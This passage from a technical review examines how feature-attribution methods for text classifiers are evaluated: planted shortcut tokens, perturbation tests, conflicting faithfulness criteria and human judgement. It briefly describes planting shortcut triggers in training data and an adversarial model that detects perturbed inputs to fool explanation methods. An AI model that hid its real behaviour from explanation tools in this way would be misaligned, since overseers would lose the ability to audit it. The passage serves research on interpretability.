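2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set each label to whatever the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger, and build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
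4. Verify that the first model uses the shortcut. It should classify almost every text in the new test set correctly, while the second model should do no better than chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every attribution method.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step turns a planted token into ground truth about the model. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on every test set with shortcuts, while the models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. So the models trained on mixed data almost always followed the shortcut, and the other words in those texts did not predict the label. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies a similar check to classifiers of images with text, and keeps only the cases in which the classifier verifiably followed the planted shortcut.

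Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One of two new tokens gives the label by itself.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens give the label only if a third new token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels. Otherwise a model could have learned that any text with a special token follows the shortcut.

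### The best method depends on the model and the settings

They planted each shortcut in SST-2, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained a BERT and a BiLSTM on each of the nine datasets. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair. The table gives the mean and the lowest precision over the nine datasets. The Integrated Gradients rows use the model's raw scores (logits) instead of its probabilities.

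| Method | BERT, mean | BERT, lowest | BiLSTM, mean | BiLSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector's components | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
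| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The gradient for a token is a vector, which can be turned into a single score in several ways. Scoring tokens by the vector's length (the L2 norm) identified nearly every planted token in BERT, with a mean precision of 0.98. Averaging the vector's components instead, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, cut the mean precision to 0.42. Some researchers consider the L2 norm unsuitable because it has no sign and can't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

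The other methods were sensitive to their settings too. For BERT on SST-2 with ordered pairs, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from the mask token to the padding token lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14. On IMDb with ordered pairs, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.71 with 3,000. A method that did well on an easy shortcut could still do poorly on a harder one. In the BiLSTM, input-times-gradient found the single token on IMDb every time but only 35% of the tokens in context.

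These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but the large ones matter to the dispute about agreement. On BERT, the worst baseline for Integrated Gradients was the padding token, which Neely and colleagues used, so their Integrated Gradients rankings for DistilBERT may also have been poor. If they were, a new method's failure to match them would be only weak evidence against it.

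### Words the model did not use

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) obtained partial ground truth without planting anything, using a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews in two stages. The first stage selects a few words, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. A word that the first stage leaves out seems to contribute nothing.

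The first stage could still pass on information through its choice of words, for instance by selecting "very" only when "good" follows it. "Good" would then influence the rating without being selected. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed only the selected words back into the network and kept the reviews for which it selected all of them again. They also required each review to contain at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

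They trained separate networks for three aspects of the beer and counted two kinds of error:

| Error | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| An unselected word ranks first | 2.9–14.8% of reviews | 2.7–4.7% |
| An unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant one | 13.9–32.1% | 9.2–16.8% |

Neely and colleagues overstate this experiment when they cite it as showing that LIME and SHAP "tend to" rank a token with zero contribution first. The networks selected only 9 to 17 words per review on average, so a random guess would have put an unselected word first about nine times in ten. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that most attribution methods are simply bad.

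Some of these errors might not be errors. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 0.9 if a text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both "nice" and "very good", the model returns 0.9 without using "nice". But the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", because "nice" matters whenever "very" or "good" is missing. A method that calculated Shapley values exactly would therefore rank the unused word "nice" above "very" and fail the test. Camburu and colleagues say they designed the test for a different question, namely which words the model relied on in the text as it stands.

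### Gender words and actor names

Two later benchmarks use more natural words. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains male, female and non-binary versions of sentences from the plots of well-known books, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The task is to tell the versions apart, so only the altered words predict the label. The score, called mass accuracy, is the share of a method's total attribution that falls on those words.

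For every version of BERT trained in the study, the best methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME and Grad-SHAP, not the plain gradient. These results do not necessarily contradict those with planted tokens, because the scores differ. A method that gives the decisive word 20% of the attribution and each of 19 other words about 4% has perfect precision but a mass accuracy of only 0.20. Gradient lengths are never negative and rarely zero, so they spread attribution over the whole sentence.

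Wilming and colleagues define correctness by the data, as Yalcin and colleagues did. BERT learned associations between gender and social roles before it was given these sentences. If it still relies on "kitchen" to predict "female", a faithful method will highlight "kitchen" and receive a lower score for doing so.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and varied how strongly each name predicted the label. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained a misleading name.

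Natural shortcuts are probably more like the weaker version, where the ground truth is less certain. The name clearly matters in a review whose predicted label changes when the name does. It may still matter in the other reviews, but its correct rank among the tokens is unknown. Eshuijs and colleagues also copied the activations of a few components from a run with the bad actor's name into a run with a neutral name, which reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. This shows where the model processes the name, but it doesn't rank the tokens.

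### Did agreement predict correctness?

Yalcin et al., Camburu et al. and Bastings et al. report how often each method was right but don't correlate the methods' rankings on the same texts. An experiment that measures both correctness and agreement on the same data is hard to find. Koenen and Wright come close, but they compared rankings on data about criminal defendants and tested correctness on simulated data.

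Their simulations do show that a method can be an outlier and still be useful. Unlike most of the other methods, plain gradients failed to track how much each feature contributed from case to case. In another test, the methods had to identify the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome. With linear effects, plain gradients did this almost perfectly, even with little training data.

The precision figures for planted tokens give a rough estimate of agreement on text. For BERT on SST-2 with a single planted token, gradient length ranked that token first in 99% of texts and LIME did so in 98%. Both methods therefore ranked the planted token first in at least 97% of texts.

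Input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline each found the planted token in only 29% of the same texts. Their precision was equal to two decimal places on all nine datasets, so they probably ranked the tokens almost identically. Someone who used input-times-gradient as the reference would then prefer Integrated Gradients, which missed 71% of the planted tokens, to the length of the gradient, which missed 1% but could have matched the reference's top token in at most 30% of texts.

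One possible reason for the shared failure, which Bastings and colleagues do not discuss, is that BERT begins by rescaling each token's embedding to a standard size. If a method takes the gradient before this step, multiplying an embedding $x_i$ by a positive number $s$ leaves the output unchanged, and so

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{ds}\, f(\dots, s\,x_i, \dots)\Big|_{s=1} = 0$$

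Input-times-gradient would then score every token at about zero, and its ranking would mostly reflect numerical error. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline computes gradients only at scaled-down copies of the input, so it would have the same problem. This would also explain why 1,000 steps gave the same precision as one.

High agreement accompanied correct answers for two methods that compute their scores differently, and probably accompanied wrong answers for two that share a computation. The theory of shared errors predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one dataset and a calculation based on published averages.

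Low agreement, as measured by Kendall's tau, would be even less informative. Tau can be close to zero when two methods both rank the planted token first but disagree about the rest, even though both methods are perfect by the only standard available.

Planting a token that should rank first fixes the order of only 10% of the token pairs in a 20-token sentence and 1% in a 200-token review. Nobody knows the correct order of the other pairs. Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find, because they are new to the vocabulary and completely determine the label. A method that finds them might still miss a word that changes a close prediction in an ordinary review.

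### Methods that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested image attribution methods that pass relevance backwards through the network by modified rules instead of using the gradient. A network's last layers determine which class it predicts, so randomising them should change the explanation. For every method they tested except DeepLIFT, the explanation was largely independent of the later layers.

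Three of the methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use the same rule, which passes back only positive relevance. Each layer then acts as a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. Whatever vector $v$ enters at the top,

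$$C v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

and the result always points in the direction $c$. The later layers can only change its size, which disappears when the explanation is normalised.

A small invented network shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each layer passes relevance to two units below it through the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second. After three layers, the two inputs' shares are 0.63 and 0.37 for "cat", and 0.62 and 0.38 for "dog", so both explanations rank the first input higher. Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in a standard image network, where LRP's explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" for one picture were almost identical.

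DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions mix at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

Methods that share a rule will agree for reasons that have little to do with the predicted class, although Sixt and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement. In a vote, the three methods that share a rule would defeat DeepLIFT. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends such methods, arguing that they show what information the network used and do not score the inputs. If so, their output should not be used to rank inputs.

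### Averaging several explanations

If nobody knows which method is right, averaging several of them might seem the safest choice. There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. Let $t$ be a token's true score, $\phi_i$ the score from method $i$, and $\bar\phi$ the average with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Then

$$(\bar\phi - t)^2 = \sum_i w_i (\phi_i - t)^2 - \sum_i w_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

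The squared error of the averaged attributions equals the methods' average squared error minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Averaging therefore helps most when the methods disagree, and it does nothing when they all make the same mistake. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) proves a result related to this equation.

The formula guarantees only that the average beats the typical member, not the best one. Suppose the top token in each of BERT's SST-2 texts were chosen by majority vote among gradient length, input-times-gradient and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients. If the last two always chose the same token, the vote would find 29% of the planted tokens, while gradient length alone finds 99%.

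Researchers have usually designed their averages to improve something other than correctness on known tokens. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) combines explanations to make them simpler and less sensitive to small changes in the input. *Provably Better Explanations* fits the weights to whichever quality metric the user chooses, so the result can't be more trustworthy than the metric. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) weights attributions by the model's accuracy and the probability of the predicted class. Those numbers are the same for every method that explains a given prediction, so they can't distinguish good methods from bad.

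*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and penalises features to which the methods give opposite signs. But Koenen and Wright note that in networks with only ReLU activations, the basic form of LRP is identical to input-times-gradient. If the network also has no bias terms, so is DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and Integrated Gradients usually behaves much like DeepLIFT. Depending on the versions used, averaging the three methods could therefore add little to using one of them alone.

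### Testing a consensus against chance

A consensus can also form around a signal that is useless to the people who need the explanation. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, studied networks that detect disease from recordings of poultry. Farms have constant background noise, such as ventilation, and a network may learn to associate it with disease. The consensus here is among four different networks, each explained with Integrated Gradients, not among attribution methods.

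To find out whether a consensus means anything, Madabushi and colleagues mark the most important parts of each network's spectrogram, a map of the sound by time and frequency. They then shift each network's marks by a random amount of time and count how much agreement is left:

$$\text{false discovery rate} \approx \frac{\text{average agreement after random shifts}}{\text{observed agreement}}$$

Constant noise occupies the same frequencies throughout the recording, so shifting the marks changes nothing and the rate is 1. If a brief cough fills a fraction $\rho$ of the recording and all $K$ networks mark it, the rate is about $\rho^{K-1}$. With four networks and a cough that fills a tenth of the recording, the rate is about 0.001.

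They tested this by adding constant high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy birds. The rate stayed near 1 for 81 of the 121 recordings with added noise and for 19 of the 139 without it. The test caught 67% of the noisy recordings, and 81% of the recordings it flagged had added noise. Because it responds to constancy, it would also reject a genuine symptom that lasted the whole recording.

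The networks did rely on the noise. In the noisy recordings that the test flagged, masking the regions on which the networks agreed lowered their confidence by 0.45 to 0.85 on average. Madabushi and colleagues count these explanations as unreliable because noise is not a symptom, but Bastings and colleagues would count them as correct because they want an attribution method to reveal this kind of shortcut.

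## Whether faithfulness tests and human judgement do better

Researchers can plant tokens in a test collection, but not in the post that a content moderator needs explained. For ordinary models and texts, Neely and colleagues recommended in 2021 that researchers replace agreement with diagnostic tests. In 2022, Neely and colleagues suggested trying several attribution methods and having a person check which explanations fit human intuition for the use at hand, possibly along with diagnostic tests. Both papers refer to the same collection of tests.

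### Five diagnostic properties

The collection comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on SNLI sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, for which annotators had marked the words that support the label. They then scored nine versions of six attribution methods on five properties:

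- **Agreement with human rationales.** This measures how high a method ranks the marked words. For each marked word, they take the share of marked words among all words ranked at least as high, then average the shares.
- **Confidence indication.** This measures how well the attribution scores predict the model's confidence. A logistic regression makes the prediction from the differences between a text's scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes.
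- **Faithfulness.** They mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with those that have the highest scores, and plot the model's performance. A good ranking makes performance fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve.
- **Rationale consistency.** If two copies of a network process a text similarly, their explanations should be similar too. The copies start from different random seeds, and some have had no training at all. The distance between their activations measures how differently they process the text.
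- **Dataset consistency.** This is the same comparison for two texts and one network.

Like some agreement studies, the two consistency tests use Spearman's coefficient. But they correlate differences between explanations with differences between the model's activations, so they judge explanations against the model itself.

When scores were averaged over the five properties, a gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and task. Some methods' scores depended heavily on how the researchers reduced a token's gradient vector to one number. For BERT on tweets, input-times-gradient averaged 0.754 with the length of the vector and 0.307 with the mean of its components. The length also did far better than the mean in the results with planted tokens. For the plain gradient, however, the choice hardly mattered here.

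The averages are a poor guide to which explanation to trust because they combine plausibility with faithfulness. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517, higher than four of the nine method versions, including a sampling approximation of Shapley values (0.481) and occlusion (0.323).

The separate properties are more informative. Gradient-based methods did best on faithfulness, but LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion did best on confidence indication. Atanasova and colleagues had expected the second result because those three methods compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence. If methods do better on tests that resemble them, the choice of test may determine which method ranks first, just as the choice of reference method does under agreement as evaluation.

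### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used faithfulness tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human annotations. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, the tokens that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

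Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when *only* the rationale is kept, so a low value is good, despite the name. Either score is negative if the probability rises after the change.

An attribution method scores every token, so DeYoung and colleagues must decide how many tokens belong to the rationale. They can take the average number that annotators marked in that dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

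When the rationale for "The plot drags badly" is limited to one word, the deletion method selects "drags", with a comprehensiveness of 0.30, and Integrated Gradients selects "badly", with a comprehensiveness of 0.20.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on their benchmark. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. That could mean LIME describes these models most faithfully, but LIME also computes its scores by removing words and recording the model's output, much as the tests do.

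### Is a perturbation test just agreement again?

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this resemblance into a general objection. A perturbation test removes or replaces the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and records the change in output. That change is itself an attribution score for the group of tokens. When the test deletes a single token, the score is exactly leave-one-out. On this view, a perturbation test measures how similar two attribution methods are, a comparison that Neely and colleagues wanted researchers to stop making.

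The objection is especially strong when only one token is removed, because comprehensiveness then equals the leave-one-out score of the token a method ranks first. The deletion method ranks tokens by that same score, so no other method could beat it on "The plot drags badly", whatever the classifier.

Ju and colleagues also tested the objection on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, with three methods that treat missing words differently:

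- **Leave-one-out** deletes the word.
- **Marg** replaces the word with other words that BERT considers likely in that place, and averages over them.
- **HEDGE** scores a word or phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens and measuring how far the prediction is from the decision boundary.

They evaluated each method with two measures from earlier papers, AOPC and AUC. AOPC is the average fall in the predicted class's probability, and AUC is the area under the curve of that probability plotted against the number of words changed. The deletion and replacement tests changed 20% of the words.

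| Test | Better if | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| AUC, deletion | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, replacement | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| AUC, replacement | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| AOPC, padding | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| AUC, padding | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

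Each method scores best when the test changes the text the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use perturbation tests to compare attribution methods quantitatively, since a researcher could pick the test that suits a new method.

The table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Leave-one-out and Marg change places when the test switches between deletion and replacement, though in one case by only 0.013. HEDGE, however, came last in all four of those tests. To make it win, Ju and colleagues padded the tokens that each explanation ranked as *un*important, which tests something closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness. HEDGE's win therefore reflects a change in what the test measured as well as in how it removed words.

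A method that resembles a faithfulness test doesn't always do best on it. Occlusion blanks out tokens much as Atanasova and colleagues' test masks them, yet gradient-based methods did better on that test. When a test removes many tokens at once, the result depends on how those tokens interact, so a method that scores tokens one at a time has no automatic advantage.

### What a measured change in output adds

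A perturbation test compares an explanation with the model's observed behaviour under a stated intervention, whereas rank agreement compares it with another explanation. The objection is right that the perturbation test's reference is also an attribution method, but the two references can go wrong in different ways.

Someone who defends the ranking from Integrated Gradients on "The plot drags badly" can say that they care about something other than deletion, but they can't say that the test is wrong about deletion, because the output did fall further without "drags". If the reference were DeepLIFT instead, they could also say that DeepLIFT had misjudged the network, and the comparison would not settle who was right.

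This makes some of the earlier studies more defensible, because Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out and Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out both measure what the model does when one word changes, which Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do not. But these researchers made the broader claim that the correlations were evidence of explanation quality in general.

So the reply answers the objection's doubt about whether the reference is correct, provided that the test states its intervention. But testers are still free to choose the intervention, and it remains unclear whether the model's behaviour on an altered text is informative about its prediction for the original.

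### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting a fifth of the words from a review usually leaves text unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause may be the loss of important words or just the broken sentences. Models can also stay confident after losing most of their input. Atanasova and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which this happened even though the few remaining words looked nonsensical to people.

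Ju and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they take from Slack and colleagues. An adversary builds a model that recognises altered inputs and hands them to a different function:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an original text} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an altered text} \end{cases}$$

The model uses $f$ for every real text but $\psi$ for all the altered texts that leave-one-out creates, so leave-one-out scores mostly reflect $\psi$. A deletion test would also measure $\psi$, so it would rate leave-one-out highly even though the scores provide almost no information about how the model classifies real texts. This is another case of shared error, which measuring the output directly doesn't prevent.

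Ju and colleagues reply that such attacks fail if people can inspect the model's structure. There is also no reason to expect an ordinary classifier to contain a detector for altered texts. It may still handle them somewhat differently from intact texts, and the risk grows with the amount of text removed. A long review with one word deleted is still a review, but a sufficiency test may keep only four words out of 200, so its results call for more caution than those of a single deletion.

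One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the words removed, as Hooker and colleagues did, but the test then measures a new model. Another is to prepare the original model for missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts in which random tokens had been masked. The model learns that a masked position carries no information, so masking a word in a test no longer produces an unfamiliar kind of input.

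This helps only with models trained in this way, and it narrows what the test measures. Masking a word that the model can guess, such as "Francisco" after "San", would change little, even if the model relies on the word when it is there.

Consistency tests depend on a similar assumption. Some researchers replace a few words with synonyms and call an attribution method unreliable if its scores change a lot while the predicted label stays the same. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have reached the same label by a different route. They trained a two-stage network that first selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and then classifies the sentence from those words alone. For 31.8% of sentences, they could change 10% of the words so that the network gave the same label but selected none of the same words. When they changed 20% of the words, the figure rose to 50.5%.

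They searched for the version with the least overlap, so ordinary rewording would have a smaller effect. The result still shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Atanasova and colleagues had seen this problem, so their consistency tests compare activations instead of labels.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of asking whether an explanation is faithful or not. The available scales for doing so can rank the same explanations differently. The three-token model $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$ shows this. Leave-one-out ranks token 3 first and ties the other two, while Shapley values tie tokens 1 and 2 for first. The table gives the results for rationales of one or two tokens taken from each ranking.

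| Test | Better if | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one token | higher | **0.3** | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, two tokens | higher | 0.3 | **1.0** |
| Sufficiency, one token | lower | 1.0 | **0.3** |
| Sufficiency, two tokens | lower | **0** | 0.3 |

Each ranking does better on two of the tests. None of these results contains a measurement error, and the formula is well defined on all the altered inputs. The results differ because the tests measure the effects of different interventions.

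Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a similar result for three published criteria. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they consider infidelity, which treats the attribution scores as forecasts:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's output, $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how far the output will fall, so lower values are better.

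Their example has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of scores, take the top two features of each as the rationale, and randomly switch off one feature.

| Scores for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
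|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first, and any two criteria put at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Both values of 19 come from the same measurement, an output of 1 when only features 1 and 2 are present. This output counts against the explanation that lists those features as sufficient for the prediction, and in favour of the explanation that lists the other two as necessary.

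Results on the ERASER benchmark give some idea of how often this happens in practice. On each of its seven datasets, the method with the best comprehensiveness out of attention, gradients and LIME also had the best sufficiency. But the order of gradients and attention differed between the two metrics on five of the seven. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on every dataset, while attention had better sufficiency on those five, usually by a small margin.

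Shanklin and colleagues consider the general requirement of faithfulness incomplete, but they do not conclude that it is meaningless or that one criterion is the true one. An explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but highlighting a set of words doesn't make clear what is being described. It may mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. Anyone who chooses a test is also choosing one of these readings, and must justify that choice by how the explanation will be used.

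They illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for denying a credit application. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors behind the score, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant who only just qualifies, because the notice should tell people where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow this choice, but their example uses an applicant with a more favourable profile.

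Knowing the purpose of the notice helps less in deciding how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

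Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but, like leave-one-out, would miss a penalty that applies when *either* of two factors is bad. Knowing how an explanation will be used can therefore rule out some tests, but it doesn't always leave only one. That is still more guidance than a researcher has when choosing between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as a reference, knowing only that both are established.

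### Rank correlation with measured effects

Rank correlation can also be part of a faithfulness test if the second ranking comes from interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used it this way in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

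They then raised the activation of each of 116 features, one at a time, at the last token and measured how far GPT-2's preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". With a linear probe, the correlation between the SHAP scores and the measured effects was 0.256 for importance (the size of the effect) and −0.054 for direction (its size and sign together). The SHAP scores therefore somewhat predicted which features had large effects, but not the direction of those effects.

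SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of input-times-gradient give identical scores on a linear probe, so Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them on a probe with a hidden layer. The three methods' importance rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured importance, and none had a significant correlation with direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they capture causal effects.

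The conclusion fits the theory of shared errors, but the experiment is a harsh test of SHAP because the scores explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on the words GPT-2 produces. SHAP scores could describe the probe perfectly and still correlate poorly with those effects if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Sarpong and Commey's first check, that both sides of a comparison concern the same output, applies to comparisons with measured effects as much as to comparisons between attribution methods.

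Averaging SHAP scores is also likely to make them poor predictors of direction. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation in the sentence and its average activation in a set of reference sentences. Averaged over many sentences, that difference is close to zero, and its sign can depend on which sentences were sampled. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.410. In a separate comparison on single sentences, SHAP scores for the sentence itself predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, which supports this explanation.

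Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a changed feature had about a 79% chance of ranking above an unchanged one. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the chance was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random ranking. The attribution methods were much better at detecting an influence that was present than one that had been removed.

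### What human judgement measures

Neely and colleagues' second recommendation is to check explanations against human intuition. But people judge an explanation by how they would solve the task, and the model may solve it differently.

Ju and colleagues demonstrate this with a BERT model trained on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions. The model was 65.7% accurate when given both the passage and the question. They then replaced every question with an empty string, so a person would have had to guess what to look for in the passage. The model kept 64.0% of its answers, including 68.4% of the ones that had been correct. In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

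An explanation that gave the question little weight would look absurd to a person, but it could be accurate for many of these answers. Someone who chose between attribution methods by intuition would prefer a method that highlighted the question.

Ju and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a model can often do without information that people consider essential, which is all their argument needs. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them. The question and the wording of the options might each have been enough to determine the answer, as "dull" and "lifeless" are each enough to make a review negative. The experiment is also a perturbation test, with the usual uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

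The ERASER benchmark shows how choosing an attribution method by its agreement with human annotators can go wrong. DeYoung and colleagues used a measure related to average precision to test how well each method's scores picked out the words that annotators had marked. The table compares attention with LIME on the five datasets for which the model used BERT.

| Dataset | Match with annotators, attention | Match with annotators, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
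|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | **0.417** | 0.280 | 0.129 | **0.187** |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | **0.244** | 0.208 | 0.036 | **0.213** |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | **0.606** | 0.544 | 0.080 | **0.223** |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.235 | **0.291** | 0.037 | **0.212** |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.395 | **0.513** | 0.105 | **0.437** |

On the first three datasets, attention matched the annotators better, but removing its highest-ranked words changed the prediction less. Attention matched the annotators best on five of the seven datasets and had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. Atanasova and colleagues also found that high scores for faithfulness and for agreement with people did not reliably go together.

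Annotators largely agree about which words support a label. On the datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this makes human judgement a reliable measure, but of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Annotators also mark words only as relevant or irrelevant, so their marks don't provide a full ranking.

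Choosing an attribution method by intuition is most harmful when the model has learned a shortcut. If a film-review classifier relies on an actor's name, a faithful explanation highlights the name, and a person who expects words like "dull" will think the attribution method is broken. Someone using the check that Neely and colleagues recommend would then choose the method that hides the model's reliance on the name.

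Human judgement is the right standard for some other questions. Sun treats *utility*, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. A moderator who must decide whether a removed post contains misinformation may work faster if an explanation highlights the doubtful claim, even if the filter responded to something else. Only an experiment with moderators can show whether it does. But if the moderator needs to know whether the filter is removing posts for the wrong reasons, the highlight is useful only if the filter relied on that claim, which the moderator cannot tell by intuition.
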